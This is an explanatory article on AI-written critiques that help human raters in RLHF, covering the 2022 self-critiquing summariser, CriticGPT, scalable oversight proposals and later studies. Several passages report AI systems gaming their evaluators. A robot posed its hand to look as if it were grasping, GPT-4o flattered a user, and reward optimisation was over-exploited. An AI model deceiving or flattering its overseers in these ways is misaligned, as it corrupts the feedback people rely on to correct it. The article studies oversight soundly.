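# AI-written critiques as help for human evaluators, from self-critiquing models to CriticGPT

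## Why would a person need an AI critic to judge an AI's answer?

In AI research, a critique is a short, plain-language comment that points out a flaw in an answer, and a critic is a language model trained or prompted to write critiques. Critics are meant to help people paid to evaluate AI outputs, called "raters" here and labelers, contractors, annotators or judges in the research papers. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic for text summaries. Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, presented CriticGPT, a critic for computer code.

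An example from the CriticGPT paper shows what such a comment can do. A user wants a Python function that opens a file, given its path, but that refuses any file outside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution first converts the path to its absolute form, which disposes of tricks such as `../`, and then makes this check:

```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

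The function raises an error if the path does not begin with `/safedir`. The code is short and carefully commented, and it looks like what the user asked for. But `startswith()` only compares characters, so the function will also open any file in a neighbouring directory called `/safedir_private`.

CriticGPT writes that the check on this line is insecure because a directory with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) can get around it. It recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder. A rater can test the claim about similar names by running `"/safedir_private/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")` in Python, which returns `True`. To find the bug unaided, the rater would have to suspect this line and then think of a sibling directory as the input that breaks it. Careful review of this kind is slow. McAleese and colleagues found that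 their raters, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one answer.

The critique is right about both flaws, but its recommended repair also needs checking because it fixes only one of them. `commonpath` handles similar names, but neither it nor the conversion to an absolute path follows symbolic links, so a link placed inside `/safedir` could still lead out of it.

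Experienced programmers make the same mistake. *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page in the Java documentation for the code-scanning tool CodeQL, describes the prefix comparison as a common way to check paths and gives the flaw a security severity of 9.3. Vulners, a database of software vulnerabilities, lists two cases from 2026, one in the translation tool Weblate and one in the TypeScript toolkit from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

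### How a rater's mistake becomes a model's habit

A wrong verdict on one function can do wider harm because developers train models on such verdicts, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI and DeepMind built an early version that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

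Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the language model GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors. Their procedure became the standard recipe:

1. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and raters rank them.
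3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number.
4. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters, who label none of the new answers. The usual way to fit a reward model turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

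P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether A was correct, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters noticed it.

Suppose raters compare the `startswith()` function with a clumsier but safe version, and most choose the tidy one because they miss the security flaw. The reward model will learn to score tidy, unsafe code above clumsy, safe code, and the fourth step will produce more of the unsafe code. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that most raters share do not, so the model learns what looks good to them.

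AI systems can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, as an early example from 2017 shows. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This helped people evaluate the robot without changing the learning algorithm, and AI critics are meant to help people evaluate a model's answers in the same way.

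Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more recent problem, flattery. After an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that gives too much weight to support and confidence, and too little to accuracy, can reinforce such behaviour. Lambert treats this as a form of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting point. This slows the decline, but the penalty depends only on how far the model has drifted, not on whether the human ratings were correct.

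RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, developers increasingly use the check as the reward. This works for some code but not all. The file function would pass automatic tests unless someone had thought to include a directory with a similar name, and that person would have little need for the critique.

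As ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become more subtle, so the raters' work does not get easier. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, calls this a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

### From expensive oversight to assisted oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be trained to do whatever would please its user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use quicker checks. They might look at whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible, but a robot can do well on both by sweeping the mess under the rug.

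In this first version of the problem, a person could judge the office properly but not often enough, so Amodei and colleagues looked mainly for ways to stretch a small number of careful evaluations over a large amount of training. By 2018, several of the same researchers were asking about tasks that a person could not judge properly at all. Three proposals from that year use AI systems in the evaluation.

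In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains on the combined answers, which are somewhat better than those it could have given alone, and the cycle repeats. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) intended the method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, but tested it on five small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Their success therefore does not show whether people can split up real questions in this way.

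In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations but can weigh each one as it comes up. The method depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical question. Formal study of the game continues, for instance in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026).

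Recursive reward modelling stays closest to ordinary RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so other models help the rater by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracking character development. People can train these helpers by RLHF because each does a simpler job than writing a novel. The helpers then make it possible to train the novelist, which may in turn help people evaluate something harder. Leike and colleagues did not know whether the helpers' mistakes would grow or shrink from one round to the next.

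A critic is about the simplest helper that fits recursive reward modelling, and McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of that method. An answer with a critique is also a debate in which one side answers and the other objects once.

### What critiques assume

RLHF relies on the assumption that people can evaluate an answer more easily than they can produce one. Leike and colleagues make this assumption for "many tasks", but concede that it fails for a bare yes or no, because judging the answer is then as hard as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds if the answer comes with an explanation.

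A critic's help must also be easier to judge than the base task, the job whose results are under evaluation, such as writing the file function. Saunders and colleagues assume that it is, and give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". They also defend the assumption by analogy with complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are. The assumption holds in the file example. An unaided reviewer has to search through every line and every possible input, whereas a reviewer with the critique already has the line and the kind of input, and only has to test them.

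The assumption that a critique is easier to check than the answer itself is less secure in other cases. A critique may make an obscure claim about a software library that the rater has never used, and checking it could take as long as reviewing the code. OpenAI also notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, while its work on CriticGPT dealt with errors that can be pointed out in one place. And the assumption covers only the flaws that a critic reports. A rater can confirm in a minute that `startswith()` allows access to the wrong directory, but has no equally quick way to confirm that the rest of the program is sound. A critique can therefore be a good reason to lower an answer's rating, but the absence of criticism is a much weaker reason to raise it.

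A critique can serve different purposes, depending on who uses it. When a human rater reads it before judging an answer, the human's judgement remains the training signal. In AI feedback, a model does the rating, largely because it is cheaper. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while a model's ratings are consistent but pass systematic biases on to any model trained on them. In self-correction, a model uses the critique to rewrite the answer, which can work without making anyone better at judging it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI combines AI feedback and self-correction. A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and a model then chooses between pairs of answers in place of a human rater.

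### Precision and recall

A critic's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of the flaws it reports that are real, and its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports. For example, a critic reviewing a program with five bugs might report four of them, along with four bugs that do not exist (hallucinated bugs). Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. A more cautious critic that reports only two bugs, both real, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%.

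Which critic helps more depends on the rater. If each comment takes three minutes to check, the rater spends 24 minutes on the first critic's comments and wastes half that time, and one bug goes unreported. The second critic's comments take six minutes, but three bugs go unreported. This assumes the rater checks every comment and always judges it correctly. A rater who believes a hallucinated bug may mark down a good answer, and that error then enters the training data.

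Precision and recall tend to trade off against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques also contained more hallucinated bugs and more nitpicks, which are criticisms that are true but too trivial to matter. They could not say which balance would be best for RLHF, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. Nitpicks can also inflate precision, since a critic that only made accurate complaints about variable names would have perfect precision. Measuring precision requires checking each comment, but recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the flaws, which nobody has for ordinary model-written code. McAleese and colleagues got around this by paying people to insert bugs.

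## Did the first trained critic help people find flaws in summaries?

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues also had people plant flaws, because ordinary summaries do not come with a complete list of their flaws. Raters who saw a critic's comments found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who did not. This is the paper's strongest result, and its other tests are harder to interpret. One of them, which was closer to how RLHF collects data, showed no reliable benefit from model-written critiques.

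### A summary and the tasks built on it

The base task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text instead of the whole. In one example, the model had to describe the setting of a short story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does the work himself. The model wrote that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, which someone who had skimmed the story might accept. But the story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", the standard player character in the video game Minecraft, which suggests that it is set in the game. The summary never mentions a game.

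Saunders and colleagues trained one model on five linked tasks, which the Minecraft summary illustrates:

| Task | What the model receives | Output in the Minecraft example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Story and question | A medieval kingdom with an active king | 6,235 |
| Detect a flaw | Story, question and answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Write a critique | Story, question and answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." | 15,277 |
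| Judge a critique | All of these and a critique | Yes, the critique is helpful | 41,724 |
| Refine the answer | All of these and a critique | A medieval kingdom "in the video game Minecraft" | 14,323 |

The researchers left the critique out of half of the refinement examples, so that the model learned to improve an answer with or without one. The training data also included many examples of question answering and general summarisation from an earlier phase of the project.

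OpenAI's contractors, who were fluent in English and paid hourly, produced the examples in three rounds. In the first, they read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and wrote one to eight questions about each, with answers. The questions were meant to require more than a keyword search. The contractors usually included one question that the text did not address, whose correct answer was a blank.

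In the second round, the raters read several model-written answers to each question, scored them from 1 to 7 and listed their flaws, starting with the worst. Each critique had to make one specific point. Raters graded it as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one before. For summaries, they also noted whether the problem was missing information, false information or poor writing. They often rewrote the answer too, fixing one flaw at a time. Any score below 7 required at least one critique, and an answer without a critique counted as flawless. This saved work, but if a rater missed a flaw, such as the reference to Minecraft, the summary could enter the training data as flawless.

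For the third round, a model trained on data from the first two wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and the raters marked the ones that pointed out a real shortcoming. If none did, the raters said whether a helpful critique was possible and could write one themselves.

The final model learned all the tasks together by supervised training, that is, by learning to predict what the raters had written. Because they used no reinforcement learning, Saunders and colleagues thought the model unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have thought of. They deliberately used one model for both answers and critiques, reasoning that any information the model had about its mistakes when answering would also be available when it wrote critiques.

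The model can also rank its critiques. When it judges whether a critique is helpful, it assigns a probability to "Yes" and another to "No", and the helpfulness score is the first divided by the sum of both:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score does not always match raters' judgments. For a short answer about Noël Oakeshott's family, six of the model's eight critiques were about missing detail on her children. Another was that the answer left out her father's opposition to her marriage. That critique scored 0.83, but the rater who checked it marked it as unhelpful. Overall, raters found the trained critic's critiques helpful more often than those of a general-purpose model given only instructions or a few examples. They found critiques written by people helpful substantially more often than the trained critic's.

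### Eight critiques beside the answer

In the main experiment, raters received a text, a question and an answer, and had to write as many different critiques of the answer as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score from highest to lowest. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

Some answers were written by the model, some by a person answering honestly, and some by the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. Each kind of answer appeared with and without assistance, which made six conditions, and for each question six different raters took one condition each. Saunders and colleagues chose texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), longer than those in the training data, because they expected critiques to help more when there was more to read. Raters had no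 time limit.

On the model's own answers, unassisted raters found a flaw in 54% of cases and assisted raters in 78%. The average score was 5.6 out of 7 without assistance and 4.9 with it. Across the experiment, assistance increased the number of critiques by about half.

The model wrote most of the critiques in the assisted condition. Assisted raters adopted about as many of its critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. If the total rose by half, assisted raters must have written about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted raters did. So the model's critiques partly added to the raters' own and partly replaced them. Some of the replaced critiques would have made the same points as the model's, but the experiment could not show whether raters who rely on suggestions stop noticing flaws that the model misses.

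An earlier trial compared different numbers of suggestions:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Critiques found per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

The first four suggestions added 0.32 critiques per answer, and the next four added nearly as many, 0.25. Raters with eight suggestions took as long as raters with none. Raters with four were 0.45 minutes faster, but with these margins of error, that difference could easily be chance. In the main experiment, each additional critique went with about one more minute of work, which accounts for the slightly longer time assisted raters took.

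These figures count critiques regardless of importance. Assistance led raters to report more major and critical flaws, but the largest increase was in minor ones. The most common complaint was that something was missing, which applies to almost any answer because a summary always leaves something out.

One of the paper's sample cases shows how such an objection can affect a rating. When asked about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, the model listed the annual budget, taxation, customs, the census and others. The unassisted rater gave this answer 7 out of 7. The assisted rater gave it 5, and the only objection was that the answer did not identify the Treasury as the government's finance department. The critic had supplied this objection, which is true but has little to do with the question, with a helpfulness score of just 0.17.

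The fall in the average score from 5.6 to 4.9 could therefore mean that raters judged better, or that they became harsher because they were shown a list of complaints. More recent evidence makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Judging a summary against its source is less subjective than answering those questions, but people can still easily disagree about what a summary "should have mentioned".

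### The planted flaws

The deliberately misleading answers can be used to tell whether raters were judging better or just more harshly. The people who wrote them recorded the flaw they planted, usually one per answer, and later checked whether other raters had found it.

In one case, the honest answer said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted rater wrote two critiques about missing responsibilities but overlooked the false claim about judges. The assisted rater adopted a critique that identified it. In another case, about a girl called Yafa, the misleading answer had soldiers taking away her mother instead of her father, and both raters noticed.

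Across all such answers, the share of planted flaws that raters found rose from 27% without critiques to 45% with them, with a standard error of 5 percentage points on each figure. That is an increase of two thirds, although the paper's list of contributions gives it as 50%. The 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But even with up to eight critiques in view, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

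The people who wrote the misleading answers also judged whether each of the other raters' critiques was valid. They accepted 73% of critiques from unassisted raters and 71% from assisted raters, while the number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. This is good evidence that raters did not simply adopt all of the model's suggestions. But the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer if both sets of figures describe the same critiques. When each critique lowers a score, invalid critiques can do more damage as the total grows, even if their share stays the same.

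Raters who saw critiques also found slightly more valid flaws that had not been planted, 0.24 per answer against 0.18 without critiques, but the margins of error are too wide to support a firm conclusion. Most of the demonstrated benefit is in finding deliberately planted flaws. A person who wants to mislead may choose different mistakes from those a model makes by accident, and the experiment provides weaker evidence about accidental mistakes.

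### Choosing between two answers

In RLHF, raters usually judge which of several answers is better, but in the main experiment they listed flaws. Saunders and colleagues had begun with comparisons. They gave raters two answers, with or without critiques, and took the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the correct choice. They hoped that one person with critiques would agree with this panel more often than one person without.

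Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been chance. Comparisons became faster with assistance, but showing any effect on accuracy required a great deal of labelling, and the team stopped the experiment.

Measuring correctness by agreement with five unassisted people may have hidden some of the benefit. If all five missed a flaw, a rater who noticed it thanks to a critique was counted as wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, since human-written critiques showed a benefit under the same standard. The simplest explanation is that the model's critiques were not good enough, which fits with raters finding them less helpful.

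The result matters because RLHF depends on people's choices between answers. A critique that reveals a minor omission in one answer changes the ranking only if the omission outweighs the other answer's flaws. An assistant can therefore help people find many more flaws without changing many of their choices. Saunders and colleagues also did not train a summariser on assisted ratings, so their paper does not show that finding the additional flaws would have led to better summaries.

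A former colleague of the team took a similar view in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, calls the planted flaws the cleanest test and explains that getting a clear result on comparisons would have taken a huge amount of human time. It describes the work as "a promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach can align AI systems in practice.

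The team also trained the model to support its critiques with quotations, which the rater could click to find the relevant place in the text. This had no effect on the number of flaws found but saved a little under a minute. A far simpler program, which highlighted the longest stretch of words shared by the critique and the text, saved almost as much time.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

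Apart from those on planted flaws, all the paper's results depend on the opinions of raters, who agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. They agreed no more often when comparing critiques than when comparing answers. The researchers may therefore have no independent way to tell whether a model has raised a correct objection to a bad summary or a plausible objection to a sound one.

Later studies have confirmed that people who check summaries without help miss many errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took summaries in which people had already marked the errors, had a language model suggest more, and checked each suggestion themselves. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 supposedly error-free summaries turned out to contain at least one. The researchers also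 discarded 181 summaries because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real.

Part of the reason may be how people form an overall verdict. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful to its source if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people's verdicts behave more like an average, so a summary with mostly correct sentences tends to pass. They looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence or sentences. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were wrong. The evidence for averaging was consistent on two of their four datasets and mixed on the others. A critique counters this habit by directing attention to one sentence at a time.

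People who see a model's reasons also tend to side with it against the original label. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed cases in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two of the researchers judged these cases with the models' explanations in front of them, and sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from another. The explanations may have persuaded them in some of these cases.

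*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) is the closest independent check on the experiment with summaries, and its results are less favourable. The researchers collected 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories. One group of raters checked these sentence by sentence without help. Another group first read a list of possible errors from GPT-4, which was instructed to find inconsistencies but not specially trained as a critic. The researchers removed false errors from the assisted group's list, then combined the rest with the errors found by the unassisted group and by themselves. By this standard, 60 of the 96 summaries were flawed.

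The unassisted group caught 35 of the 60 flawed summaries. The assisted group caught 50, more than the researchers had caught on their own, but also rejected about 15 of the 36 sound summaries. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones accepted, was 79.2% without help and 70.8% with it. In one story, a woman curses a man through his child. A summary correctly described the child as a victim of the curse, since the child suffers from it too. GPT-4 criticized this description, and raters accepted the criticism because the man was the target.

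The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assisted group. Subbiah and colleagues treated as real every error that the unassisted raters reported, so those raters could not, by definition, have rejected a sound summary. One group also worked sentence by sentence, while the other worked on whole summaries. Still, 15 false alarms in 36 is a lot. Saunders and colleagues had found that assistance hardly changed the share of valid critiques, but the later result suggests that this may depend on the critic, the raters and the difficulty of the text. The choice of answers also matters. Saunders and colleagues measured validity only on answers with a deliberate flaw, so they could not tell how often critiques lead people to reject a sound summary.

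In the 2022 experiment, the critic was also trained on critiques from the same pool of raters that it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their raters more careful. The training data included thousands of examples of what these raters objected to when they paid attention, so the critic could point out similar problems when they did not. This is useful, but more modest than showing raters problems they could not have found themselves. The critic would probably also have picked up any blind spot that the raters' critiques shared.

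Topic-based summarization was a limited test of how much critiques can help. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that people understand these summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. An attentive rater with an hour could probably have found most of what the critic found. On harder material, critiques might help more because there is more to miss, or less because raters can no longer tell good critiques from bad ones. Saunders and colleagues warn that their positive results might not carry over.

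Saunders and colleagues published the training data and the results of the assistance experiment, including the misleading answers with their planted flaws. When McAleese and colleagues later applied the same basic idea to code, they trained the critic with RLHF and made planted flaws central to its training and evaluation.

### Using a critique to rewrite the answer

A critique that identifies a real flaw should also help to repair it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having models revise their own summaries, with no person involved until the final comparison. Critiques helped the largest models write better summaries, provided that the researchers first sampled several critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Small models gained little or nothing.

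It is doubtful that revising summaries with critiques works better than simpler methods. Revised summaries beat the originals about 60% of the time, which the Alignment Forum post calls suggestive but not decisive. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, as ranked by the model's own flaw detector, worked about as well for a similar amount of computing. Making eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

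The Minecraft summary suggests one reason. The model corrected the setting when it was given the critique about the video game, but it also added the video game when the researchers asked it to improve the summary without telling it what was wrong.

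## Can a model explain every flaw it can detect?

A model's critique can help a rater only with the flaws it describes. If the model can detect that an answer is bad but cannot explain why, the rater may still give the answer a high score. Saunders and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much of what their model could detect appeared in its critiques.

The researchers had reason to expect that a model would detect some flaws it could not explain. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. A mathematical error should be easier to explain, but the researchers were unsure that a model could explain every error it noticed even there.

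### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues compared generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing them. A discriminator is a model that says whether an answer is flawed without saying why. Writing a summary, scoring it and commenting on it are such different jobs that their success rates cannot be compared directly, so the researchers used each ability to choose an answer and then measured how good the chosen answer was:

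- **Generating:** take one answer from the model, with no selection.
- **Discriminating:** take N answers and keep the one that the discriminator considers least likely to be flawed.
- **Critiquing:** take N answers, have the model criticise each of them, and have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. Keep the answer that comes off best.

Researchers call this kind of selection best-of-N, and in the main results N was 2. If selecting with the discriminator yields better answers than selecting with critiques, the model probably detects some flaws that it does not explain. Because the answers being compared are to the same question, recognizing that a question is hard does not improve the discriminator's score.

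Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A perfect selector with two answers to choose from fails only when both are wrong, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time, so accuracy rises to 84%. The researchers often expressed such improvements as a win rate against a single unselected answer, with a tie counting as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong, the formula is:

win rate = (1 + accuracy with selection − accuracy without selection) / 2

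In the example, a perfect selector would have a win rate of (1 + 0.84 − 0.60) / 2 = 62%. A random selector would leave accuracy at 60% and have a win rate of 50%. The gap between them is only 12 points, so small differences in win rate can matter.

A selector choosing from N answers cannot have a win rate above 1 − 1/(2N) against an answer picked at random from the same N. If no two answers are equally good, the random pick is the best answer itself with probability 1/N, which counts as a tie, or half a win. Otherwise the best answer wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore 1 − 1/N + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers. Against a newly sampled answer, a perfect selector choosing between two answers wins only two times in three, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best. Ties lower the limit further, to 62.5% for best-of-2 when answers are only right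 or wrong.

### Better models leave subtler flaws

More capable models make subtler mistakes, which also makes a critic's job harder. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability, each criticising its own summaries. Raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% for the best. But the larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a rater had found a flaw. The models' ability to criticise was therefore improving faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise.

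The researchers did not claim that this trend always holds. It was less clear on simpler tasks, and they did not know whether it would continue if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

Larger models were better at critiquing, but they were also better at discriminating, so the gap between the two abilities did not close. On summaries, the discriminator's lead stayed about the same at every model size. When a person judged eight critiques of each answer instead of one, the selected answers were somewhat better, but they still seemed worse than the discriminator's choices.

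For summaries, all these measurements rely on raters who miss many flaws themselves. The researchers therefore added tasks in which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. The gap had a different sign on different tasks:

| Task | What a critique must identify | Which chose better answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a text | Any real shortcoming | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT: find true/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that is not satisfied | Discriminator |
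| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
| RACE: answer multiple-choice questions about a text | A wrongly answered question and the right choice | Critiques |

Part of the discriminator's lead on summaries may come from recognising who wrote them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could learn the writing styles of particular raters and guess that some of them write worse answers. Such a guess can be right even when the discriminator has found no flaw in the summary for the critic to explain.

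### How critiques can beat a discriminator

Critiques could choose better answers than the discriminator did because something other than the model checks them. In the addition task, the model has to criticise both sums, including any that are correct, and a program that knows the right answer throws out the false criticisms.

Suppose the model cannot tell which of two sums is wrong, but when it criticises a wrong one, it names the wrong digit 80% of the time. The checker always rejects the criticism of the correct sum and accepts the criticism of the wrong sum 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, it rejects both and chooses at random. It therefore chooses the correct sum 90% of the time, while a discriminator with the same knowledge would do no better than chance.

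Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of having a person check critiques, since a model can suggest possible flaws and the person can reject the wrong ones. But the advantage depends on how accurate the checker is. The program never accepts a false criticism of a sum, while raters accept some false criticisms of summaries.

The researchers also ran a simplified version of two-step debate in which no person checked the critiques. In two-step debate, a model answers, a model criticises, and the judge accepts the answer only if the criticism is not helpful. Using the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries from their assistance experiment, the researchers measured how often they could identify the honest one from the discriminator's score, and how often from the helpfulness score that the model gave its own best critique. They used the second score on the assumption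 that a misleading summary should attract a more helpful critique.

The critique score improved as the model wrote more critiques to choose from, but it stayed below the discriminator's score and seemed to be levelling off. So for this task, training on the critique scores would probably have worked less well than training directly on raters' verdicts.

This is a negative result for one simple form of debate. The helpfulness score was a poor measure of how serious a flaw was, because the model had learned to predict whether raters would find a critique helpful and may have scored nitpicks highly. The task may also have favored the discriminator, since raters' occasional careless mistakes tend to cancel out in training.

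A critic may have an advantage over a discriminator when every rater misses the same flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Raters would label the vulnerable code as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the vulnerability, and a rater who could not have found it might be able to confirm it.

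### What CriticGPT's discriminators missed

McAleese and colleagues later studied the same question using code. They trained discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, adding good and bad code from many other sources to make the discriminators as accurate as possible. The task was difficult for small models, and performance improved steadily with size.

In the 10% of cases where the researchers' largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. More generally, the discriminator's scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract "what the model knows", and they did not pursue the gap further.

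The 54% figure does not show that critics are better than discriminators overall, because the researchers chose cases where the discriminator had failed. Almost any method whose mistakes only partly overlap with the discriminator's would look good on those cases. The researchers did not report how the discriminator performed on bugs that the critics missed. The critics also had an advantage, as in the addition task, because they could raise several possible problems and the rater who checked whether they had caught the bug had a description of it.

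The result undermines a natural reading of the 2022 measurements, in which a discriminator uses everything a model knows about an answer's flaws and a critic puts part of that fixed knowledge into words. If critics catch many bugs that a well-trained discriminator misses, the discriminator's performance cannot be the upper limit on what the model can detect. A positive gap between discriminator and critic still shows that critiques leave something out, but a gap of zero would not show that the model had explained every flaw it could detect.

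### Is there a single store of knowledge?

More recent experiments suggest that what a model can detect depends heavily on how it is asked. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 140 flawed proofs of competition problems. They searched for a set of instructions in which at least one would lead the model to the actual error in each proof. The model found 137 of the errors with twelve different instructions, and 108 with the strictest single instruction.

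These instructions also made the model reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so it would be a poor judge if one objection out of twelve were enough to reject a proof. As in the addition task, someone had to know which objections were right. Still, the model found errors that it missed when asked more generally.

Naik and colleagues also noticed that when a step in a proof lacked a justification, the model sometimes invented one and accepted the proof instead of reporting the gap. One of the twelve instructions made use of this by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

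A model can also detect an error while solving a problem without saying so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, makes an error in its working and never mentions it, but still gives a correct final answer. A person reading the working would see the error but no sign that the model had detected it.

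Even on simple facts, a model's answers can conflict depending on whether it is generating an answer or verifying one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and later replaced the answers with new ones. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new one. There is therefore no single answer to what such a model knows.

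Davidson and colleagues also found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and lost the ability to recognise it more slowly than the ability to state it. This fits the usual assumption that judging is easier than generating. But a discriminator that still accepts outdated answers will pass errors that the generator no longer makes.

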